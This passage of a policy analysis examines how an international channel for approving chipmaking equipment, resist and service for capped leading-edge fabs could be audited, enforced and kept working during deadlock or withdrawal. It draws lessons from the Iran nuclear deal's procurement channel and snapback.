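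Governments would also have reason to worry about the secretariat itself. The Volcker inquiry concluded that the head of the UN office running the Iraq programme had corruptly made nearly $150,000 from Iraqi oil allocations, which he denied. A fab secretariat would hold information worth much more than that to a competitor. Recruiting staff would also be difficult. Resolution 1409 called for experts from the widest possible range of countries, but most people who understand EUV lithography have worked for one of a few toolmakers or chipmakers. The secretariat could bar staff from cases involving former employers and from joining a chipmaker for some years after they left, but it would have to pay them well to accept these restrictions.

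Random audits would let governments check the secretariat without seeing every file. Suppose two experts from rival countries examined 5% of the 5,000 orders, or about five files a week. If the secretariat had wrongly passed 20 orders in a year, the chance of finding at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 50 bad orders, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 92%. The audit would probably miss a single important one, so it should include all large orders.

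The auditors could work under the conditions Scher and colleagues propose for inspecting AI training data and code. They would view files on site under supervision, the facility would log what they opened, and they could not take data or storage devices away. An expert can still remember a number, so these precautions protect long process recipes better than a single figure such as the exposure count. For such figures, the auditors could report only whether the secretariat's calculation was correct.

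## Checking use and finding purchases made outside the channel

After an approved machine arrives, somebody has to check that the buyer uses it as declared, and somebody has to look for purchases made outside the channel. The Iran deal made exporting states responsible for checking use, at least for dual-use goods. Nobody in particular was assigned to look for outside purchases, so the UN depended on whatever governments chose to report.

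### End-use checks in Iran

By mid-2017, about 18 months after the channel opened, no country had reported checking how an Iranian buyer was using its goods, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Nine UN Security Council reports issued between June 2018 and December 2023 don't mention any such checks either, although they cover approvals, notices and suspected breaches.

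This doesn't prove that no one visited to check. Exporting states didn't have to publish their findings, and an embassy could have sent someone to look at a machine without telling the UN. But an unreported check would not have reassured the other governments.

A likely reason for the lack of reported visits is that no rule required them and no government lost anything by skipping them. The cost of travel can't explain it. The Council approved 37 sales in almost ten years, so one visit for each would have meant about four a year, divided among as many as five exporting states.

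The institute wanted any member of the working group to be able to make such visits and report the results to the Security Council and the IAEA. This change would have required the Joint Commission's agreement. The institute also suggested a step that the United States and its allies could have taken at once, which was to veto any proposal without a scheduled visit. A fab channel could include an inspection date in every approval for a machine.

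### Goods that went around the channel

In April 2018 two governments told the UN about goods they thought should have gone through the channel. The United Arab Emirates had seized four shipments on their way to Iran, the earliest in May 2016. The United States reported carbon fibre and aluminium alloys that had already reached Iran. It later said the aluminium weighed at least 50 tonnes.

The UN asked the countries where the goods were made whether the items met the thresholds on the dual-use list. The table combines the replies in the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General* (2018) with those the UN Security Council published in June 2019.

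| Goods | Reply | Did they need approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 tungsten segments (seized) | They contained no more than 90% tungsten | No |
| 10 capacitors (seized) | Their ratings didn't meet the list's criteria | No |
| Mass spectrometer (seized) | It met the criteria, and an investigation was under way | Yes |
| Titanium rod (seized) | The exporter said it was not covered, but its government needed to examine the rod | Unsettled |
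| Carbon fibre (delivered) | It didn't meet the criteria | No, though the United States had said yes |
| Aluminium alloys (delivered) | The re-exporting country had no indication that they met the criteria | Disputed |

Only the spectrometer, an instrument that measures the elements and isotopes in a sample, clearly needed approval. The Emirati authorities had judged from declared specifications or specialised tests that all four seized items needed it. If the manufacturing countries were right, the Emirati authorities were wrong about at least two of them.

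The tungsten and capacitor cases were settled less than eight months after the Emirati letter. The spectrometer investigation was still open after 14 months, and the next three reports, from December 2019, June 2020 and December 2020, gave no outcome for it or for the rod. The rod case should have been easy to settle, since the Emirates had seized the rod and a laboratory could have tested it.

The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement* criticized the lack of outside verification of the manufacturing countries' replies. The aluminium case supports this criticism. The country that made the alloys cleared its companies because they had not shipped the metal to Iran themselves, which left open whether the metal met the threshold. The country that re-exported it reported only that it had no indication of a problem. It made sense to ask manufacturers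 first because they know their products best, but their governments had an interest in finding no fault. An independent laboratory should have made the final determination wherever a sample existed.

A few later cases reached the UN. In December 2021 the UN Security Council reported on shipments from Germany to Iran in January and June 2020. The UN had learned of possible transfers from public reports, including a press release by German federal prosecutors. Germany confirmed the shipments but said the goods were not on the list. Norway had charged a person with helping four Iranian researchers test aluminium, a listed material, in 2018 and 2019. Customs officers could not have intercepted that help, because it was a service and nothing had to cross a border.

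This short list is a poor measure of how much trade went around the channel. The institute wrote in 2017 that governments shared only limited information with the UN about Iran's purchases, and that UN staff had trouble getting access to goods that countries had intercepted.

### No small penalty for a small breach

If the government of the country that exported the spectrometer had concluded that the exporter broke the rules, it could have prosecuted the company under its own law. But the Iran deal set no specific penalty for Iran short of snapback, the return of all the earlier UN sanctions. The institute pointed out that the deal also had no procedure for making Iran give back goods it should not have received.

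Snapback was far too severe a response to the purchase of one laboratory instrument outside the channel. It would probably have ended the deal, including the enrichment limits that the channel was there to protect. Iran could also have replied that it had made a mistake, or that getting approval was the exporter's job. Governments therefore had good reason to leave a small breach unpunished, and Iranian buyers could expect them to do so.

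The deal let a participant with an unresolved complaint stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", so a government could have withheld only some of what it had promised. However, nobody had agreed beforehand on the penalty for a given breach. Any partial penalty would have started a new argument, and Russia or China could have vetoed one that needed a Council resolution. The institute suggested several intermediate steps, including slowing approvals, halting them and reducing civil nuclear cooperation. Slower approvals would have been a weak threat to Iran because it hardly used the channel.

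They would be a much stronger threat to a fab, which needs deliveries every week. The risk there is of overreacting, since a suspension of all deliveries could stop production within weeks. Many breaches will also be innocent. In 2018 British customs seized seal kits and O-rings bound for Iran because the exporter had no valid licence, and the exporter then applied for one and got it, according to the United Nations. A fab agreement could fix its responses in advance:

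| Breach | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Late or inaccurate report | Correct it, and audit the site more often for six months |
| A module that the fab can't account for | Deduct it from next year's allowance, plus one more |
| Unapproved upgrade | Reverse it, and approve no new machines for a year |
| Hidden machine or refused inspection | Suspend the site's standing approvals until inspectors have access |

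Toolmakers would need to face penalties too, because many breaches would be partly or wholly their fault. In the Iran channel, the exporter was at fault for the missing application, but the only international penalty fell on the buyer.

### What inspectors could check in a fab

A leading-edge fab is easier to monitor than a scattered group of Iranian factories, partly because companies already keep most of the necessary records for commercial reasons.

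| Record | Who keeps it, and why | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number and site of each machine | The toolmaker, for warranties and service contracts | Older machines that owners resell or move without its help |
| Service log | The toolmaker, to bill for work and plan its parts stock | Repairs by the fab's staff or another company |
| Returned parts | The toolmaker, to refurbish them | Parts that the fab reports as lost or destroyed |
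| Deliveries of wafers and resist | The suppliers, to bill for them | Stocks, waste and supplies from other sources |
| History of each wafer | The fab, to trace defects | Anything the fab leaves out or falsifies |

Companies didn't design these records to catch cheating customers, and a toolmaker has little commercial reason to ask why a fab needs so many parts. The approving body would have to get copies of the records directly from the suppliers and compare them with the fab's declarations.

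Checking that the machines are present is easiest. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus, so an inspector can walk through the example fab, count its ten scanners and compare their serial numbers with ASML's list. Wafer output is harder to verify. If the fab declares 67,000 wafers a month and each needs 20 EUV exposures, the scanners should log about 1.34 million exposures a month. If they log 1.41 million, the extra 70,000 could come from repeated exposures, test wafers or 3,500 undeclared wafers.

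Deliveries of blank wafers give a separate estimate:

wafer starts = blanks delivered − blanks added to stock − test wafers

Resist deliveries provide a rougher check on both figures. To hide production, a fab would have to make the scanner logs, the wafer supplier's invoices and the resist supplier's invoices all agree with a false total. This is difficult, but small errors in the records could still hide some production. If inspectors could not account for 3% of the blank wafers, the gap would be about 2,000 wafers a month, enough for 120,000 of the largest AI chips before subtracting rejects.

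None of these counts would show whether the fab was making AI chips or phone chips. For that, inspectors could examine finished wafers chosen at random. If 1% of the wafers declared as phone chips actually carried AI processors, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The inspectors might not need to see the chip design. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI chips but several hundred phone processors, so anyone can tell the two apart by looking at the wafer. This test would fail if designers built AI processors from several small chips, as some already do, and the inspectors would then need an expert to identify the circuit.

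An inspector would have to be in the fab to choose the wafers. Keeping one on duty at all hours takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person can work about 35 of them. Two posts would take ten people per site. Even at €200,000 each, they would cost €2 million a year, less than 1% of the price of one EUV machine. Chipmakers would object much more to the risk of leaks than to the expense.

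Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access of this kind can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. They also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for checking claims about chip production. A large fab employs thousands of people, and many of them would notice an extra production line. But few would speak in a country where reporting to foreigners could mean prison, so whistleblowing and interviews should supplement the counts rather than replace any of them.

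Treaty designers have rarely combined inspections with control of equipment. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, three of the eight proposals include fab inspections, but not the two that control fab equipment. (One of those two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, does propose fab audits.)

### Diversion of chipmaking equipment since 2024

National export controls provide some evidence of how well supplier records work. In February 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had shipped ion implanters to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, without the required licences. Ion implanters add impurities to silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, four to five years before the penalty.

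In this case the toolmaker knew where its machines were going. An approving body that relied on the company's delivery list could have located every machine, but it would also have relied on the company to say that a licence was missing. The body would therefore have to compare delivery records with its own list of approvals. The fine was about twice the value of the shipments, which shows that a government can punish a serious breach heavily without cutting off all trade.

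Other cases concern where machines and parts are used. In October 2024 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued that tools American companies had lawfully sold for less advanced Chinese fabs were helping advanced fabs nearby. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine partly from components of older ASML machines and export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon.

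Lawful sales were much larger than any known diversion. In October 2025 the US House select committee on China found that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five leading toolmakers. Much of this spending was legal because American, Dutch and Japanese rules differed. This suggests that gaps between supplier countries' rules could matter more to a fab agreement than smuggling. A single international list would close many of those gaps.

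These cases come from controls that one side imposed on another. Under an agreement, a capped state might divert less because it would have accepted the rules and could lose its supplies by breaking them. But it would also have more machines that it could divert, since a party to the agreement could presumably receive EUV scanners, which China has never lawfully received.

### What China can make for itself

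An import channel can't review equipment that a fab buys from a manufacturer in its own country. China is trying to produce every type of chipmaking equipment domestically. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when adding capacity, with some leeway for advanced lines where local tools were not yet available.

Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already sell etching and deposition tools in volume, but lithography is harder. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was comparable to those ASML sold many years earlier, and some of its parts were still imported.

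The EUV prototype is more ambitious. According to the Reuters report, a team that included former ASML engineers finished it in Shenzhen in early 2025. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to produce working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The optics were particularly difficult because Chinese institutes had to match the precision mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML.

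A working prototype is also a long way from a production machine. ASML showed its first EUV prototypes in the 2000s and took more than a decade to reach volume production. China could move faster, since it knows that the design works and employs people who have built one. But a fab needs machines that run for most of the month, with a steady supply of mirrors and light-source modules. Even a Chinese EUV machine that processed 50 wafers an hour and ran half the time would do only about a seventh of the work of a current ASML model:

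(50 × 0.5) ÷ (230 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

Chinese firms have made more progress with resists for older DUV machines than with ArF resists for immersion machines. Researchers at Tsinghua University described a new tellurium-based EUV resist in 2025, but it still has to pass the years of testing that a fab requires. China was still importing large amounts of resist from Japan in early 2026, so substitution is far from complete.

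Slow or unreliable approvals could speed up substitution, as Japan's 2019 licensing rule did in South Korea. But even with reliable foreign supplies, a government might pay for inferior local tools in case the agreement fails.

### From scanners to know-how

EUV scanners are the easiest of the four inputs to account for. Only a few hundred production machines exist, and ASML makes and services all of them, so it should be able to locate almost every one from its own files. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to their owners, leaving more than a fifth without a clear owner. Older DUV machines are harder to track than EUV scanners because there are thousands of them and some have changed hands several times.

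Photoresist comes next. Few companies make the advanced grades, and stocks don't last long, so a fab using undeclared photoresist would have to keep buying it. Spare parts are harder to check. Expensive modules have serial numbers and go back to the maker, but a fab can strip parts from a retired machine, as the Chinese prototype shows. Retired scanners should therefore stay on the register until someone confirms that their main modules have been destroyed or sold to a named owner.

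Service is the hardest to account for. A toolmaker can log its engineers' visits but not what a former employee remembers or what the fab's technicians learned by watching. The Norwegian case involved the same problem on a small scale. An approving body could reasonably count authorised visits and software downloads, and should assume that repair skills will spread.

### Import approvals without production monitoring

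The Iran deal limited centrifuges through more than its import channel. It also called for the IAEA to monitor Iran's own production of rotors and bellows, the main moving parts, for 20 years. When Iran stopped applying the deal's transparency measures in February 2021, the agency lost much of its information about this production. It later warned that it would need "to establish a new baseline" for centrifuge production if Iran returned to the deal, according to a December 2023 UN Security Council report.

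The import channel stayed open throughout but could not fill the gap. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% rose from 17.7 kilograms in November 2021 to 130.3 kilograms in October 2023. The channel received no proposals in that time. Iran was building its centrifuges at home, and anything it still bought abroad for them didn't appear in any application.

A capped state with its own toolmakers could do the same with chips. Suppose it installed 20 home-made DUV machines, each processing 100 wafers an hour for 60% of the time, and each wafer needed 80 exposures:

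20 × 100 × 730 × 0.6 ÷ 80 ≈ 11,000 wafers a month

That is about a sixth of the example fab's output, and the import channel would have no record of it. Many of the chips might be defective, but a government that wanted AI chips badly enough could accept that.

This would happen in countries other than China too. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can supply a fab in Arizona without exporting anything, and a Japanese resist maker can supply a Japanese fab. An agreement that reviewed only imports would treat countries unequally depending on what they make. The approving body should therefore review every delivery to a capped fab, domestic or foreign, as the MIRI draft requires for equipment. Toolmakers in capped states should also declare each lithography machine they build and allow inspectors at their factories, much as the IAEA monitored Iran's rotor production.

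A government could try to evade such a rule by setting up an undeclared toolmaker, but the machines would still have to be used in a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret leading-edge fabs infeasible for now, though they expect this to change if dangerous AI needs fewer chips. Until then, inspectors at the known fabs have a good chance of finding undeclared machines.

While leading-edge fabs depend on ASML, an import channel without production monitoring could still slow the growth of capacity and give other governments early notice of large orders. It could not show that a fab was keeping to its cap, and it would become less useful with each machine that a capped state learned to build. Production monitoring could verify the cap without an import channel, but a government could then buy spare capacity for use after a breakout. If negotiators could agree on only one of the two at first,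 they should choose production monitoring, because its records would also show which purchases were worth controlling.

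## Keeping the channel working when a participant leaves

When the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, it gave up its vote in the working group but kept its power over the sales through its own sanctions. The other participants went on approving proposals, and Security Council approval still made a sale lawful under UN rules. *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) explains that some US sanctions returned immediately and others over several months.

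A German toolmaker with an approval letter could therefore deliver its machine legally and still face American penalties. The channel offered these sellers no guarantee or compensation. The UN's reports don't include the number of approved sales that fell through for this reason, but new proposals soon became rare.

The withdrawal also left doubt about which rights the United States had kept. In 2020 it tried to bring back the UN sanctions through snapback, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Iran's Foreign Ministry later wrote that the Council had confirmed the United States had no standing to do so. A chip agreement should say that a state loses its votes, and its right to start any procedure, on the day it gives notice of withdrawal.

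### How the channel ended

Snapback was designed so that no permanent member of the Council could protect Iran with a veto. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach. The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto, because any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by blocking that resolution.

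France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's excess enriched uranium, heavy water and centrifuges, and its restrictions on inspectors. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and resumed negotiations. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT).

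Paragraph 12 of the UN Security Council resolution ended the procurement channel at the same moment, three weeks before it was due to expire. Even if the notification was invalid, as Russia and China argue, the channel expired on 18 October.

The older system came back in its place, at least on paper. The 1737 Committee, a sanctions committee of all 15 Security Council members named after the resolution that created it in 2006, can approve exceptions case by case. The exemptions for Fordow and Arak also survived, although the United States had bombed Fordow in June 2025.

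### Sales the Council had already approved

Companies that had delivered their goods were probably safe. The resolution said that snapback was not meant to harm anyone whose earlier business had complied with the deal, and it encouraged governments to reduce any such harm.

Undelivered goods had much less protection. The restored sanctions did not apply retroactively to existing contracts, provided that carrying them out was consistent with the deal, resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions. The last condition removed most of the protection, because the previous resolutions restricted trade in the items the channel was set up to approve. A machine tool approved in 2017 but still in a German warehouse in October 2025 would probably have failed that condition. A later repair visit might have failed it too, since the channel's approvals also covered technical assistance.

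Few companies can have had unfinished contracts when the Iran channel closed, because no state had submitted a proposal since June 2021. Fabs would have far more at stake. Some chipmakers want to order scanners for delivery in 2029 or 2030, so many paid orders would be outstanding when a government left. The agreement should specify in advance that the toolmaker keeps any undelivered machines meant for a departing state, and should specify who refunds the deposits. It should also protect the toolmaker from lawsuits, much as Resolution 2231 urged governments to block Iranian claims over contracts that sanctions had prevented companies from fulfilling.

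### The legal dispute over resolution 2231

UN sanctions on Iran apply today only if the European notification was valid. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025 unless snapback had already restored the earlier sanctions.

The European case rests on the wording of the resolution. The United Kingdom told the Council that a participant only had to notify it of an issue that it believed was significant non-performance. Russia, China and Iran reply that the Europeans first had to complete the deal's own dispute procedure:

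| Step | Days allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Joint Commission considers the complaint | 15 |
| Foreign ministers consider it | 15 |
| Advisory board gives a non-binding opinion | 15 |
| Joint Commission considers the opinion | 5 |

The Europeans started this procedure in 2020, but according to Sedehi, the Joint Commission never met to consider the complaint and the later steps never took place. Sedehi adds that the Europeans had earlier made the same argument against Iran when Iran reduced its commitments in response to the American withdrawal.

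The text supports the Europeans' reading on this point, because the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures before turning to the Council. The other reading is still arguable, since the deal is an annex to the resolution and the two were meant to work together.

The dispute was made worse by a shortage of time. The dispute procedure and snapback together take 80 days, but the Europeans sent their notification 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. They would have had to begin by the end of July to finish both in time. A chip agreement could avoid this problem by suspending its expiry date while a complaint is open.

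Russia also argues that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves. According to the UN Security Council's record of a March 2026 meeting, Russia said they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and had kept sanctions in place after October 2023. Lawyers call this argument the clean hands doctrine, and Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has treated it cautiously. The doctrine would also make any penalty clause hard to use, because by the time an agreement is failing, each side can usually point to a breach by the other.

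Iran's remaining argument is that the Europeans acted in bad faith by going ahead even though Iran had signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, says Iran had not provided a required report on the nuclear sites hit in June. Iran withdrew from the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board demanded information and access.

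The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored. Russia says the Secretariat's staff broke their duty of neutrality by doing so. No court has ruled on the question, and Sedehi expects many governments may cite the dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

### A restored committee that cannot work

Snapback brought the sanctions back without a vote, but the committee that oversees them decides almost everything by consensus. Russia and China, which deny that the committee exists, can therefore block its decisions. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list in April and rejected the candidates for the committee's panel of experts. The committee also had no chair. Massoud (2026) reported in August, in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*,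 that the dispute had also kept the Council from appointing chairs for its other committees for a record eight months.

The committee did complete some routine business. The United States said in March that the committee had received and approved requests for exemptions. Under the committee's rules, a proposal passes if nobody objects within ten days, which may explain how it approved the requests even though two members consider it defunct.

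In June, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The idea was sensible but needed a request from the divided Council.

The expert panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. The United States proposed a one-year extension, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The panel had never started work, because its members needed approval by consensus. The veto did not abolish the committee, which has no fixed term.

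Washington said it would concentrate on getting a chair appointed and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). By 1 October it was also pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, Massoud reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). One possible model is the monitoring team that the United States and its allies formed after a Russian veto ended the UN's North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence without Russian or Chinese consent, but it has no authority over governments that don't join.

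### What should happen to supplies when governments cannot agree

The body that approves supplies for capped fabs could be paralysed in the same way, so the agreement has to specify what happens to deliveries if it is.

During a deadlock, continuing supplies at the last approved level is better than stopping them or letting them continue without limit. Fabs can keep making what the agreement already allows, but they can't add capacity until the governments settle their dispute. Stopping supplies would let any member shut down a rival's fabs by refusing to take part, while unlimited supplies would let a government that wants to expand its fabs gain by causing a deadlock. Under the last-approved-level rule, a member that likes things as they are has no reason to settle. The rule would be tolerable for a year or two if it also let fabs replace a worn-out machine with one of the same rated speed.

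This default is safe only while inspectors can still check that the fab keeps to its cap. The rules should therefore separate a deadlock from a withdrawal:

| Situation | Parts, service and resist | New machines and upgrades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments deadlocked, inspectors still at work | Continue at the last approved level | Wait, except for like-for-like replacements |
| Capped state gives notice that it will leave | Replace only what inspectors see the fab use | Stop |
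| Capped state shuts out inspectors | Stop | Stop |

The provisions in the last two rows should take effect without a vote. Without the provision in the middle row, the departing government could use the notice period to stockpile for several more months.

Inspectors need the same protection from deadlock. The Iran panel needed consensus to appoint its members and a new resolution each year to continue. Fab inspectors should have a mandate that lasts until the governments vote to end it, and their director should stay in office until a successor takes over. Their budget would need to be secure for at least a year ahead, so that no member could stop inspections by withholding money.

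Stopping supplies should not release a capped state from its other duties. Iran said in 2015 that it would treat snapback, the return of UN sanctions, as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, so using that penalty risked ending whatever nuclear limits remained. A chip agreement could suspend a state's supplies while keeping its cap and its duty to admit inspectors in force, and set out how normal deliveries would resume. This would give a government in a dispute over a single fab a reason to stay in the agreement, though a government that had decided to break its cap would ignore it.

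### Can one supplier state stop deliveries alone?

The Netherlands could cut off the supply of all new EUV machines by refusing export licences, and Japan could cut off most EUV resist. The United States could also halt ASML's deliveries of these machines, because they contain American technology. A treaty can't remove these powers, but it can set conditions for using them.

Letting one supplier act alone would allow a faster response to a breakout. If Japan saw evidence that a fab had begun one, a month spent persuading other governments would give the fab another month to make extra chips. But a government that can act alone may use export licences as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Both the Dalian case and Japan's 2019 controls raised that suspicion.

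A time limit on suspensions would address both concerns. A supplier state could suspend deliveries to a fab for 30 days if it gave its evidence to the inspectors. Deliveries would then resume unless the inspectors confirmed a breach or a majority of the other governments voted to continue the suspension. A compliant fab with two months of photoresist in stock would keep running through the 30 days. The supplier would have to wait some months before suspending deliveries to the same fab again, so that it couldn't renew the suspension indefinitely.

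None of this would protect the channel if the United States left the agreement and turned against it, as it did with the Iran deal. The effect would be worse for fabs, because a leading-edge fab can't run without ASML in the way that the Iranian car industry could manage without a German machine tool. The other parties could continue inspections but couldn't quickly replace American parts, so an agreement on chip supply depends on continued US support.

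### How long a fab could run after leaving

If the government of the example fab left the agreement and switched every wafer to AI processors, the fab would start about 4 million AI chips a month, including defective ones. The fab could continue until its scarcest supply ran out.

For the light-source or similar modules in the earlier parts example, the calculation has to include the life left in those already installed. On average they are halfway through it:

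months of production = spare modules ÷ modules used per month + half the life of a module

The ten scanners use 14 modules a year, or about 1.2 a month, and each module lasts about 8.6 months. With the two spares that the return rule allows:

2 ÷ 1.2 + 8.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 6 months

Without a return rule, the fab could also draw on the two-year surplus from the earlier example, and the installed modules would add another six months. Both figures hold only if the fab's own technicians can fit the modules and no other part fails first, neither of which is certain.

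Resist would run out sooner if the agreement limited stocks to two months. The other governments' delay matters as well, because the fab goes on receiving resist and parts until they stop deliveries:

months of production = months of stock + months until deliveries stop

| When deliveries stop | AI chips with 2 months of resist | AI chips with 6 months of resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the day the state leaves | 8 million | 24 million |
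| After 30 days, as in snapback | 12 million | 28 million |
| After 80 days, for a dispute procedure and then snapback | 19 million | 35 million |

An automatic stop to deliveries is worth more than a small reduction in stocks. If the governments took 80 days to stop deliveries, a fab with two months of resist would make more than twice as many chips as it would under an automatic stop. Because resist spoils, storing more than six months' supply would add little to output.

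The totals are rough because wafers take months to finish and need fresh resist at many steps. A sensible manager would stop starting new wafers before the resist ran out and save what was left for those already on the line.

Other capped states could also respond by switching their own phone-chip lines to AI processors. Their first extra chips would lag behind the departing state's by however long they took to notice and decide. If they took 30 days, a departing state with one such fab would have a lead of about 4 million chips, but its rivals would still be receiving resist after its own had run out. The prospect of this response should discourage a government from leaving, provided that its rivals have comparable fabs and that it doesn't make the critical supplies itself. Stock limits would do little to restrain Japan, which makes resist, or the United States, which makes many tools and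 parts.

#### Signs of stockpiling

A government planning to leave would try to stockpile supplies first, and most ways of doing so would leave some trace. A capped fab could order its full allowance while using less, report modules as destroyed to avoid returning them, or claim more test wafers than it ran. It could also keep parts from retired scanners or store resist at an uncapped plant owned by the same company. Any one of these might have an innocent explanation, but several in the same half-year, across all of a country's capped fabs, would justify a physical count of every store.

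#### When the supplier is the one that leaves

Low stocks make compliant fabs vulnerable. If Japan left and stopped selling resist, a fab with two months' supply could be idle for ten months or longer, because qualifying a replacement would take a year or more. The IAEA guards against a similar risk by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which states can buy for reactor fuel if their normal supply fails. The approving body could hold resist outside the capped states and release it only to fabs that passed inspection.

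But resist, unlike uranium, does not keep for decades, so a reserve would need constant replacement. Ten months' supply for the example fab would be about 6,700 litres, and most of it would expire before the fab could use it. A reserve could cover perhaps three or four months. For the remaining months, fabs would need a second qualified supplier in another country, which would weaken Japan's power to stop a breakout.
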